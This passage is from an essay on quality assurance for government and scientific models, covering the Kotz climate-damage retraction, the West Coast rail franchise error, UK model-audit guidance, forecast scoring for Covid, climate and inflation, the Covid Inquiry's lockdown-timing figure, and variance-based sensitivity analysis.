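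A single country can have this much influence because extreme values have a large effect on a regression, the usual method for fitting such relationships. For the same weather, a year of −90% growth shifts the fitted line about thirty times as much as a year of −3% growth.

Kotz's team works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces part of the problem to Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so the data jumped where the two series met.

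In a second critique, Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute concluded that the study had underestimated its uncertainty (Schötz 2025, *Matters Arising*). He pointed out that neighbouring regions often have good and bad years together, so a hundred regions provide less information than a hundred independent cases.

The Potsdam team corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures calculated across two data sources, controlled for economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Hsiang objected that the team had changed the method as well as the data, and compared this to altering an experiment to get the desired answer. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction still ignored strong correlations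 between distant regions in the same economic zone. The team replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

The team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were too large for a correction, and said it would submit a new version. The retraction does not mean that climate change will cost little, since Bearpark's team still found a loss of 23% by 2100 without Uzbekistan. But a central bank can't put a single number on how far the paper's estimate moved, because it fell to 17% with the authors' corrections and to 6% with Uzbekistan removed.

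On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users of its scenarios to take the retraction into account and promised a new method by the end of 2026. Its list of publications from April to October 2026 did not include the new scenarios.

Reproducing the result would not have exposed the error. *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) makes the study's files public, and anyone who ran the original code on the original data should have got 19% again. The files were still valuable because outsiders could change the data and see how the result changed. Peer review had missed the problem, although one anonymous reviewer admitted "a hard time in believing the results" because the losses seemed so large. Comparing the growth figures with the World Bank's would have supported that suspicion and given the reviewers a reason not to proceed.

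### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the British Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to replace Virgin Trains on the West Coast Main Line, which links London and Glasgow. Virgin challenged the decision in court. While preparing their defence, officials found mistakes in the department's calculations, and the government cancelled the competition in October.

The mistakes concerned a loan that each bidder's parent company had to promise in case passenger revenue fell short. An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, then chief executive of the energy company Centrica, found that officials had calculated the loan with a model built for another purpose. They had also failed to adjust its results, which were in 2010 prices, for later inflation, so the loans were too small. If inflation were 3% a year, for example, covering a shortfall of £100 million in 2010 prices would take about £156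 million fifteen years later.

Bidders could not catch the mistake because the department had not shared the model with them. Officials had also set the final amounts at their own discretion, contrary to the department's guidance, so the competition might have been cancelled even if the arithmetic had been correct. The cancellation cost taxpayers at least £50 million, partly because the government refunded the bidders' costs.

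Even if the program in this case had no bugs and its output was reproducible, the officials still needed someone to ask what the output meant and whether it suited the new use.

### What the British government changed

The Treasury responded with a review of models across government, led by its most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, and published in March 2013. Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting* reports that the review identified 484 "business-critical" models. A model is business-critical if it drives major funding decisions, if a department needs it to carry out its plans, or if its errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. The review made eight recommendations. It also encouraged departments to publish lists of these models, as the Ministry of Defence (2025) notes in publishing its own. The Treasury also wrote into its rules that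 each department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, is responsible for checking its models.

A working group was set up after the review, and in 2015 it published the Aqua Book, a guide for analysts. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, July 2025), distinguishes verification, which checks whether the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its users and their purpose. The West Coast loan model might have passed verification for its original use, but it would have failed validation for the new one.

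The guide requires some independent checking of all analysis, by a colleague or an external auditor, depending on how complex the work is and how much harm an error could do. Analysts should also keep a log of their assumptions, recording how much each one affects the result, how reliable it is, who made it and who approved it. Reinhart and Rogoff would have had to write down in such a log why they counted each country once.

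The new edition adds advice on "black box" models, including many AI systems, whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to explain. Checkers cannot compare such a model's code with its equations, so they have to rely more on testing its outputs.

The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) states that departments and their agencies "should" publish a list of business-critical models at least once a year. The guide uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that departments must either follow or give reasons for not following.

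The most detailed audit of departments' practice is the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 17 departments and examined 12 models closely. It found 962 business-critical models on departments' registers, about twice Macpherson's total, but departments used at least six definitions of "business-critical", so the two figures are hard to compare. Only nine of the 17 departments had published their own lists since 2013, and four had updated them since January 2017. The auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 models they sampled.

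Checks inside departments were also often weak. A second analyst sometimes reviewed a model, but that analyst usually came from the same team. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected both before publication. The auditors also found that no single body was responsible for making sure departments followed the guidance.

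Later evidence about compliance is thinner. A National Audit Office guide, *Quality assurance of models* (2023), noted that significant weaknesses remained, but it relied on the 2022 audit. The National Audit Office's *Audit insights* (2026), which covers financial accounts, reports that the 17 major departments had to adjust the value of their assets and liabilities by £21.2 billion during the 2024–25 audits, and that auditors repeatedly found weaknesses in basic financial data. Large errors therefore still reach the auditors, but the adjustments had many causes, including misread accounting standards, so the total does not measure how many models were wrong. Departments' written rules now seem much better than in 2012, but the evidence that departments follow them is patchy and mostly several years old.

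### Sensitivity auditing

Even a department that followed all these rules could have a well-checked model that rests on a doubtful assumption or answers the wrong question. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed a wider review that they call sensitivity auditing. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input changes a model's output. Sensitivity auditing also examines where the inputs came from, who chose the question and how people use the answer. The title refers to a priest in an Italian novel who uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, as experts can do with mathematics. Their seven rules each add something to a technical check:

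1. *Check for rhetorical use.* A model with many adjustable numbers can support almost any conclusion. Reviewers should therefore ask whether someone chose the conclusion first, which they could not learn from bug-free code.
2. *Hunt for assumptions.* A Dutch institute estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind this figure, including the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all. The most troublesome ones came before the institute's own calculation, in numbers borrowed from other fields.
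3. *Look for manipulated uncertainty.* Modellers may understate the uncertainty in their inputs to get a usable answer. Companies may also exaggerate it to delay regulation, as tobacco firms did. An ordinary check takes the stated ranges as given.
4. *Find sensitive assumptions before critics do.* This is mainly a rule about timing. Kotz's team could have left out one country at a time before publishing.
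5. *Be transparent.* Outsiders should be able to repeat the analysis and see which choices the answer depends on. An internal review does not give them that.
6. *Do the right sums.* The calculation may be correct but leave out what matters. For a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, modellers assumed that water seeped down through the rock by at most 1 millimetre a year. Traces of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests then suggested about 3 metres a year, probably because water ran through cracks, as it did with the pesticides. Later attempts to confirm the traces gave conflicting results.
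7. *Test the answer to the main question, varying all the assumptions together.* Checking each part of a model separately can miss errors that matter only in combination, such as the omitted years and the weighting in the debt study.

The rules also call for a wider group of reviewers, including people from other disciplines and people whom the policy affects. This would have helped with the Dutch estimate, since its weakest numbers came from outside the modellers' field. But reviewers can always list more assumptions, and every model has some that look bad in isolation. A similar exercise for a study of nuclear accident costs listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions, and the people consulted largely rejected the model as a policy tool. That may have been the right outcome, but officials still had to decide what to do about nuclear power. A useful audit therefore identifies the assumptions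 that could change the decision. The Dutch reviewers did something close to this by ranking assumptions by their likely effect on the result and then scoring the evidence for each.

### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, when Covid-19 models were in the news every day, Saltelli, Bammer and 20 colleagues published a shorter set of principles in Nature. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* was written for politicians and citizens as well as modellers.

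Their advice on assumptions largely repeats the earlier rules, but it also makes anyone who relies on a model responsible for demanding an analysis of its uncertainty. They mention a British transport model that depends on a guess about how many passengers each car will carry 30 years from now.

They also warn against hubris, by which they mean adding detail for its own sake. A technical reviewer normally checks whether each part works, not whether the model needs it. The Yucca Mountain model had 286 sub-models, but its size was irrelevant because a single quantity, the speed of the water, was poorly known. The authors go too far in claiming that predictions typically get worse as modellers add more phenomena. They themselves praise weather models, which are extremely complex, because forecasters have tested millions of their predictions. Complexity is most dangerous where nobody can test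 the results in this way.

Their point about framing is close to Parker's view that a model must suit its purpose. They add that technical terms can hide value judgements. For example, a cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure needs a figure for how much society should pay to prevent a death. Checking the code cannot settle that figure, so the modellers should state it openly.

The principle about consequences is the most distinctive because it deals with what happens after a model produces a number. The example given is the forecast of 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 if the government took no action, made with the Imperial College model later known as CovidSim. The modellers' own analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 when they varied only one parameter, yet readers could easily take the single figure as precise. A prominent number can also draw attention away from matters that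 are harder to count, such as civil liberties.

Finally, modellers should admit ignorance. The authors praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question". A technical check cannot lead to this answer, because it starts from an existing number. Admitting ignorance is useful advice for a minister's advisers, but only if they can also say what the minister might do without the number.

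### Objections to more checking

Checking takes skilled people away from other work, and most analyses in government are too minor to justify an outside audit. The Aqua Book therefore recommends checking in proportion to the risk. Some of the most effective checks take little effort. Leaving out one country at a time only requires running the same program once for each country, and asking whether a figure is in 2010 prices takes a minute. Independently rewriting a large model can take months, so it makes sense only when a great deal depends on the result.

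Delay is a harder problem, particularly in an epidemic, when people could die during a week's wait for a review. Officials can run the quick checks first, act provisionally, and then continue with the slower ones. The central banks' network faced no such emergency when it adopted Kotz's estimate within seven months of publication. It could have published results from both the new damage function and an older one until others had examined the new one.

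Opponents of regulation can also use demands for transparency to delay it. Saltelli and colleagues describe a 2006 American proposal for stricter standards of risk assessment, which critics saw as an attempt to bog regulators down "in the name of transparency". Setting deadlines for reviews and applying the same standards to industry's models are better responses to this risk than keeping a government's own models secret.

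A health ministry cannot publish patients' records so that others can repeat its analysis, but it can publish the code with invented records and let an independent analyst run the code on the real ones in a secure office. Code is less often confidential than data. The Department for Transport, for example, could have shown bidders how it calculated the loan without revealing anybody's bid.

David Pannell is an Australian economist who builds models for environmental policy. In *Modelling versus science*, a post on the blog Pannell Discussions, he argues that governments should not use a model's results unless the modeller publishes the code and data. He also thinks peer review is usually too cursory for big policy decisions and recommends independent audits of the key results. An absolute rule would exclude some good models that depend on private records, but publication should be the default,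 and departments should have to justify any exceptions.

Pannell also doubts that bad modelling causes much bad policy, because model results are only one influence on decisions, often a minor one. His example is an Australian programme to control salt in farmland. Many policymakers took a report to predict that 17 million hectares would turn saline, although it said only that this area was at high risk. In Pannell's judgement, the figure had no effect on how much money each eligible region received, which depended mainly on how much new money the states provided and on a wish to give every region a fair share. Policymakers ignored sounder modelling in the same report, which showed that farmers in most places would have to replant a very large part of the land to control the salt. That finding undermined the programme's strategy of spreading money thinly over many small projects.

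The objection is right that better checking would not have saved that programme. It also applies to the debt study, since politicians who already favoured spending cuts could have cited other research. But some models leave much less room for judgement. Once the central banks' network adopted Kotz's damage function, its estimates of losses rose for everyone who used the scenarios, and the West Coast calculation helped to determine how much companies had to promise. A department with few people to spare should therefore start by checking models whose output goes straight into a contract, a payment or another model.

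## Testing the model against what happened

A model can predict badly even if the data are right and the code has no bugs, so officials also need to compare its output with what happened. A match is weaker evidence than it seems. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds them at home with the paper cannot conclude that it is raining, because they may have another reason for staying in. Likewise, when a model fits the data, another model may fit them equally well, as the two versions of the growth model did with R at 2.0 and 2.72.

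Some hydrologists tried to avoid this problem by dividing their data in two. They fitted the model to the first part and then checked it against the second, a step they called verification. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the second part poorly, and the modellers then adjust the parameters until it fits both, which makes the second part calibration data too.

Later events provide a stricter test. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models years after they were calibrated. None of the models had accurately predicted what happened. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on a period too short to include the full range of natural conditions. Five studies are too few to give a general failure rate, but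 they show that a model can match past data well and still predict poorly.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that the more tests against data a model passes, and the more varied those tests are, the more support it has. The most useful are out-of-sample tests, which compare a model's output with data not used to build or fit it.

### Many forecasts or one

Some tasks allow more tests of a model against what happened than others. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses the term "model-land" for an imaginary world where a model's assumptions hold exactly. If 30% of a model's runs end in a recession, the probability of a recession in model-land is 30%. The real probability may be quite different, because something the model leaves out may cause or prevent a recession.

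In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, such as predicting tomorrow's exchange rate, forecasters use the same model hundreds or thousands of times and soon learn the outcomes. They can then test the model against the real world by scoring its forecasts.

In climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may come long after the model is out of use. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they could not first build up a record of such forecasts. For these tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend using expert judgement to decide how far to trust the model, and stating its limits clearly.

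In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range that covered the middle 90% of model results. It therefore put the chance of an outcome outside that range at about 33% rather than 10%. Nobody can check this judgement before 2100, but it is more useful to someone designing a sea wall than the unadjusted range.

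### How to score a forecast

An average error of eight patients a day means little until we know how hard the forecast was. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a naive forecast that needs no model, such as "the same as last week":

skill = 1 − (model's average error ÷ naive forecast's average error)

If a model of hospital admissions has an average error of 8 and a naive forecast that repeats last week's figure has one of 10, the model's skill is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, meaning its error is a fifth smaller. If the model's error is 15 and the naive forecast's is 12, the skill is −0.25, and the hospital would do better to use last week's figure. Even a sophisticated model can easily do worse than a simple alternative. Thompson and Smith point out that a modern weather model run to forecast a year ahead provides less information than a list of past temperatures for that time of year.

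Many forecasts come with a range. If modellers give 95% ranges, the outcome should fall inside about 95 times in 100. If it does so only 80 times, the ranges are too narrow. A handful of forecasts is not enough to show whether ranges are too narrow. Ranges that contain the outcome only 70% of the time still have a 17% chance of containing it five times out of five, if the forecasts are independent.

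Forecasters could also capture nearly every outcome by giving very wide ranges. One common score for a 95% range discourages this by adding the width of the range to 40 times how far the outcome fell outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model predicts 80 to 120 admissions and another predicts 50 to 150. If 100 patients arrive, the first scores 40 and the second 100. If 130 arrive, the first scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440 and the second still scores 100.

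The record of what happened may itself be unreliable. In Britain, news reports on Covid-19 relied heavily on the number of positive tests, which depends on who gets tested. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, mention a study based on such data in which contact tracing appeared to increase transmission. They think it much more likely that tracing simply found more cases. They prefer the Office for National Statistics survey, which tested a random sample of people.

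*Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) replies that the survey was slow. On 11 December 2020 it reported that infections in England had fallen, when case counts already pointed to a new wave. Both points are right, but they apply to different uses. Officials who need an early warning may have to use case counts, but someone scoring a model a year later can wait for the survey.

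### Covid-19 deaths and cases in the United States

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a good example of a forecasting record like those kept for weather. From April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups. The groups submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the results.

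Estee Cramer and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2022. They scored 27 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths, nationally and by state, up to October 2021. They compared each model with a naive forecast, which assumed that deaths would stay at the latest weekly level, with a range based on earlier changes. Two-thirds of the models beat the naive forecast. The rest did not, although their teams had enough expertise to submit forecasts throughout the period. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. A combination of all the eligible models was the most consistently accurate.

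Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, partly because deaths follow infections by several weeks, so forecasters already have some evidence of upcoming deaths. Velma Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million one- to four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly cases from August 2020 to December 2021. Most models beat the naive forecast overall. But while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges.

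As with the weather model trained without strong cyclones, average scores did not reveal this failure, which occurred when forecasts mattered most. The record supports using the combined forecast of deaths to plan for the next few weeks, but not using a case forecast to decide that a hospital can do without extra beds next month. Officials should therefore ask for scores for periods of rapid change as well as for the whole period.

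### Climate projections since 1970

Climate scientists cannot wait for thousands of outcomes, but some of their projections are now old enough to test. Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming observed after each was published. Ten were consistent with observations.

A projection of this kind can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its builders guess wrongly how much gas people will emit. To separate these errors, the researchers also compared projected and observed warming per unit of extra heating, using estimates of the heating that actually occurred. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

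The best-known example is James Hansen's 1988 projection. In the scenario he considered most plausible, the world warmed about 50% more than it did. Much of the error came from overestimating methane and the ozone-damaging industrial gases that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Hansen's model responded to a given amount of heating roughly as the world did.

This correction is fair for judging whether the model's physics is reliable. It does little for someone who used the 1988 projection to plan for a particular temperature, because they needed the assumed emissions to be right too.

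The early projections are also more impressive than the later ones. In 1970 the world had not warmed noticeably for about three decades, so a projection of substantial warming was a risky prediction that came true. By 2007, extending the recent trend would have worked fairly well. The 17 projections are not independent either, since later modellers built on earlier work. The test also covers only the global average, so it misses regional errors. Models have generally simulated warming in the eastern tropical Pacific since about 1980, but observations show little warming or even slight cooling. This error matters to governments because temperatures there affect rainfall on several continents.

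Older climate models have a good record, but newer ones are not necessarily as accurate. In 2022, Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that some of the latest models project warming that is too fast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already stopped relying on a simple average of the models for its main projections of global temperature, and used evidence such as past warming to narrow the range.

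### Inflation at the Bank of England

Thompson and Smith class year-ahead inflation forecasts as climate-like because the economy and the models can change a great deal before the same question comes up again. They do so even though the Bank of England has published inflation forecasts every quarter since the 1990s, which might make the task seem weather-like.

In November 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at about 5% in April 2022. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024, Bernanke reported that the Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, but that other central banks and forecasters had made similar errors. He also found that the Bank's software was out of date and that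 its main economic model had serious shortcomings.

The Bank showed its uncertainty with fan charts, whose shaded bands widen into the future. It expected outcomes to fall inside the fan 90 times in 100. Thompson and Smith complain that economists treat such charts as real probabilities, whereas climate scientists adjust their model results first. This criticism is a little unfair to the Bank, because its policy committee used its own judgement to set the width of the bands. But the committee based much of that judgement on forecast errors from calmer years, which were a poor guide to 2022. Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing alternative scenarios.

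In November 2024 the Bank began publishing scenarios alongside its main forecast, and a year later it began publishing each committee member's reasons for their vote. These changes make it easier to see what the forecast depends on, but they do not by themselves make the forecast more accurate. It will take years of outcomes to show whether the new methods improve accuracy.

This record is hard to score for two further reasons. When inflation stays above the fan for several quarters, the misses all come from the same shock, so they provide less evidence than the same number of misses with separate causes. The Bank also sets interest rates to bring inflation back to 2%, so its forecasts for two or three years ahead are usually close to 2%. A constant forecast of 2% would be hard to beat at that range, and the Bank's low forecasting skill there would be partly a result of its own policy.

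### When people act on the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Imperial College forecast 510,000 British deaths if neither the government nor the public did anything about the virus. The government imposed a lockdown a week after the forecast was published, so nobody could test the forecast against the actual number of deaths.

Such a forecast is a conditional projection, a statement of what would happen if certain conditions held. Hansen's scenarios were conditional on emissions, and the Bank's forecasts are conditional on a path for interest rates. Most model results that ministers use to compare policies are also conditional, since at most one of the policies will be carried out.

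The danger is that no outcome will count against the model. Its defenders can say that the warning worked if deaths are low and that it was correct if deaths are high. Modellers can avoid this by stating the conditions in advance as measurable quantities, such as the number of contacts people have each day. If the conditions turn out differently, they can rerun the same model with the measured values and compare the result with what happened, as Hausfather's team in effect did for emissions.

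### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

A claim about a past that never happened is even harder to test. On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions during the pandemic. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* states that the government should have imposed the mandatory lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier, and that modelling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The report's Executive Summary goes further, stating that modelling "has established" a 48% reduction.

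The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. This team, based mainly at Imperial College London, fitted a model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and test results in seven English regions. They then ran it again with different lockdown dates:

| First lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
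|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

With the 48,600 fixed, the number of deaths avoided ranges from 10,200 to 32,700. That range covers only uncertainty within the model. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for the first wave, and the total for the whole pandemic might have been different.

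In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Inquiry's wording in a letter to it, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, but did not question the conclusion that lockdown came too late. The letter said that the word "established" overstated the confidence a model can give, and that the Inquiry had described the wrong scenario. Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, had confirmed that in the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, such as advice to avoid social contact, began a week earlier. The paper had not made this clear.

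In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, agreed with the first point that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report used more cautious words. On the second, he replied that the clarification did not change the position. He also argued that the Inquiry's finding rested on all the evidence it had heard, of which the model was only an illustration.

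### Which measures moved

The second criticism matters more than Connah's reply suggests, as results from a simpler model show. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) estimated growth rates directly from confirmed cases. Cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect. After the lockdown took effect, they fell by about 4% a day.

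If cases grow 21% a day, they multiply by 1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8 in a week. Moving both sets of measures a week earlier therefore leaves about 1/3.8, or 26%, of the cases, a reduction of 74%. Arnold and colleagues obtained the same reduction from their simulations, and estimated that there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

Moving only the lockdown has a smaller effect. Suppose infections grow by 21% a day until the voluntary measures, and fall by 4% a day after a lockdown that follows a week later. The result then depends on what happens during the week in between:

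| What happens a week earlier | Infections grow 6% a day in between | Infections fall 2% a day in between |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of measures | 74% fewer infections | 74% fewer infections |
| Lockdown only | 41% fewer infections | 10% fewer infections |

These are rough figures for an invented epidemic, not estimates for England. They show that if the voluntary measures were already working, an earlier lockdown alone might have achieved little, while starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier would still have achieved a great deal. The Inquiry's sentence was about the lockdown, but the model's figure was for starting both earlier.

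The calculation also assumes that people would have followed the advice just as closely on 9 March, when fewer people had died, as on 16 March. Neither Knock's model nor Arnold's can test that assumption.

### Critics and defenders

Critics doubted the model itself as well as the Inquiry's wording. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt an earlier version of the Knock model. In the original, the trend in contact rates could change only at 12 chosen dates, most of which were dates of government decisions. Wood and Wit let the data determine when the rate changed, and reset two delays to the values in the studies that Knock's team had cited. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown, so infections were already declining.

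They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under other lockdown dates. Among other things, it left out infections caught in hospital and did not separate key workers, who kept going to work, from people who stayed at home. Such omissions matter more for answering a "what if" question than for summarising the data. The objection is strong against the precise figure but weaker against the broader claim that earlier action would have saved lives, which depends on little more than the epidemic's rapid growth in early March.

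Arnold and colleagues cite two other models that support that broader claim, estimating that acting a week earlier would have avoided about 28,000 and 30,000 deaths. All these models project the benefit from the same early growth, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They were right about the word "established", as Connah conceded, but an uncertain model result is not necessarily speculative.

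Johnson adds that a lockdown can save lives even if infections are already falling (R is below 1), because it makes them fall faster. In early 2021, deaths in England fell by about 28% a week under lockdown, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. Johnson calculates that about 65,100 would have died if deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, a rate assumed for illustration.

### Indirect tests

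Some of the assumptions behind the figure can be tested, starting with the dates of infection, even though nobody can observe an England that acted a week earlier. Many people remember cases rising until lockdown and then falling, but this sequence doesn't prove that lockdown caused the fall, because it would appear either way. Wood and colleagues point out that governments use lockdown as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and that every wave has to end eventually.

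A better test estimates when people caught the virus. Wood and colleagues worked backwards from deaths, using

expected deaths on day t = sum over d of (fatal infections on day t − d) × (share of those deaths that come d days after infection)

In their data, half of those who died did so within about 23 days of infection, but the delay varied widely. They looked for the smooth curve of infections that best accounted for the daily deaths. In England, infections peaked before the first lockdown. Among the waves they examined in ten countries, the peak coincided with a full lockdown in only two cases, the first lockdown in Belgium and the second in Italy.

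A smooth curve could blur a sudden drop and make the peak seem earlier than it was. Wood had tested this and found that the timing held up. REACT-2, a large separate study, asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, and their answers also put the peak before lockdown. People may misremember dates or confuse Covid-19 with a cold, but these errors differ from those in the death data, so the agreement is some evidence that the timing is right. Together, the two methods make it doubtful that infections surged until the eve of lockdown, as Knock's model implied.

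Countries that chose different policies offer another test. Early in 2020, a different Imperial College study projected about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. This was the closest scenario to what Sweden did, but fewer than 6,000 people died. Part of the error may have come from the scenario's assumptions rather than the model, since Swedes may have reduced their contacts by more than assumed.

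A later case in Britain comes closer to testing the same kind of advice. In December 2021, government advisers used models from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Warwick to warn that the Omicron variant could overwhelm hospitals. The government did not lock down again, and patients filled far fewer hospital beds than in the main scenarios. The actual outcome fell within the range of only one scenario, from Warwick, which assumed Omicron was 10% as severe as the earlier Delta variant. According to Wood and colleagues, the advisers had not presented that scenario as credible.

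Neither case tests the Knock model directly, and the Omicron projections may have failed mainly because of their assumptions about severity. A fairer test would be to rerun each model with the severity and contact rates that researchers later measured. If the projections were still much too high, the problem would be in the models themselves.

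## Measuring how far the answer depends on the inputs

Officials usually have to decide before anyone can rerun a model with measured values. They can still use sensitivity analysis to see how much the answer would change if each uncertain input took other plausible values. Uncertainty analysis, which usually comes first, gives the spread of possible outputs without tracing it to particular inputs.

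### One input at a time

The obvious method is to change one input at a time, keeping the others at their best estimates, and record the new output. Each result is easy to interpret because only one input has changed. The method works perfectly for a linear model, in which the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. It can fail when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

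Suppose a trader's gain equals the amount of a currency they hold multiplied by the change in its price. Both numbers can be positive or negative (traders can bet on a fall), and the best estimate of each is zero. An analyst who changes only the holding finds no effect, because the price change is still zero, and one who changes only the price finds no effect because the trader holds nothing. Testing one input at a time therefore reveals no risk, although the trader could lose a lot of money when both differ from zero.

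Changing one input at a time also leaves most combinations untried when there are many inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, picture the ranges of three inputs as the sides of a cube. Someone who starts at the centre and uses this method never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs its equivalent fills only 0.25% of the space. Interactions often matter most in the untried corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

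### Dividing up the variance

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. The analyst:

1. gives each uncertain input a range, and decides how likely each value in it is;
2. draws a value for every input at random, runs the model, and repeats this many times;
3. calculates the variance of the outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean;
4. divides that variance among the inputs and their interactions.

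For the last step, analysts often use two measures that go back to the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

where Y is the output, V means variance and E means average. To find the numerator, the analyst holds Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and sees how this average varies as Xᵢ moves through its range. If the inputs are independent, Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ.

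The total index also counts every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E(V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

This is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every input except Xᵢ.

A product of two independent inputs, Y = X₁ × X₂, shows how the indices work. X₁ could be the number of infections in an epidemic and X₂ the share of infected people who die, each divided by its best estimate. Both then have a mean of 1, and suppose both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of each input's square is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so

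V(Y) = 1.25 × 1.25 − 1² = 0.5625

For a fixed X₁, the average of Y is X₁ × 1, which has a variance of 0.25. X₁ alone therefore explains 0.25/0.5625, or 44%, of the variance of Y, and so does X₂. The remaining 0.0625, or 11%, comes from the interaction between them.

If both means are 0, as in the trader's case, the average of Y is 0 for any fixed X₁. Neither input explains anything alone, and the interaction explains everything:

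| | Means of 1 | Means of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone (S₁) | 44% | 0% |
| X₂ alone (S₂) | 44% | 0% |
| Interaction | 11% | 100% |
| Total index of each input (T₁ and T₂) | 56% | 100% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the same interaction.

The two indices have different uses. A high first-order index means measuring the input better would make the answer more certain. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists finding the most valuable new data in this way as one of the method's main uses. A total index near zero means modellers can fix the input anywhere in its range with little effect on the answer. A low first-order index does not justify fixing the input, as the trader's case shows.

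### CovidSim and Report 9

CovidSim, an Imperial College model adapted from a simulation of pandemic influenza, shows what this can add in practice. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 16 March 2020) used it to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States.

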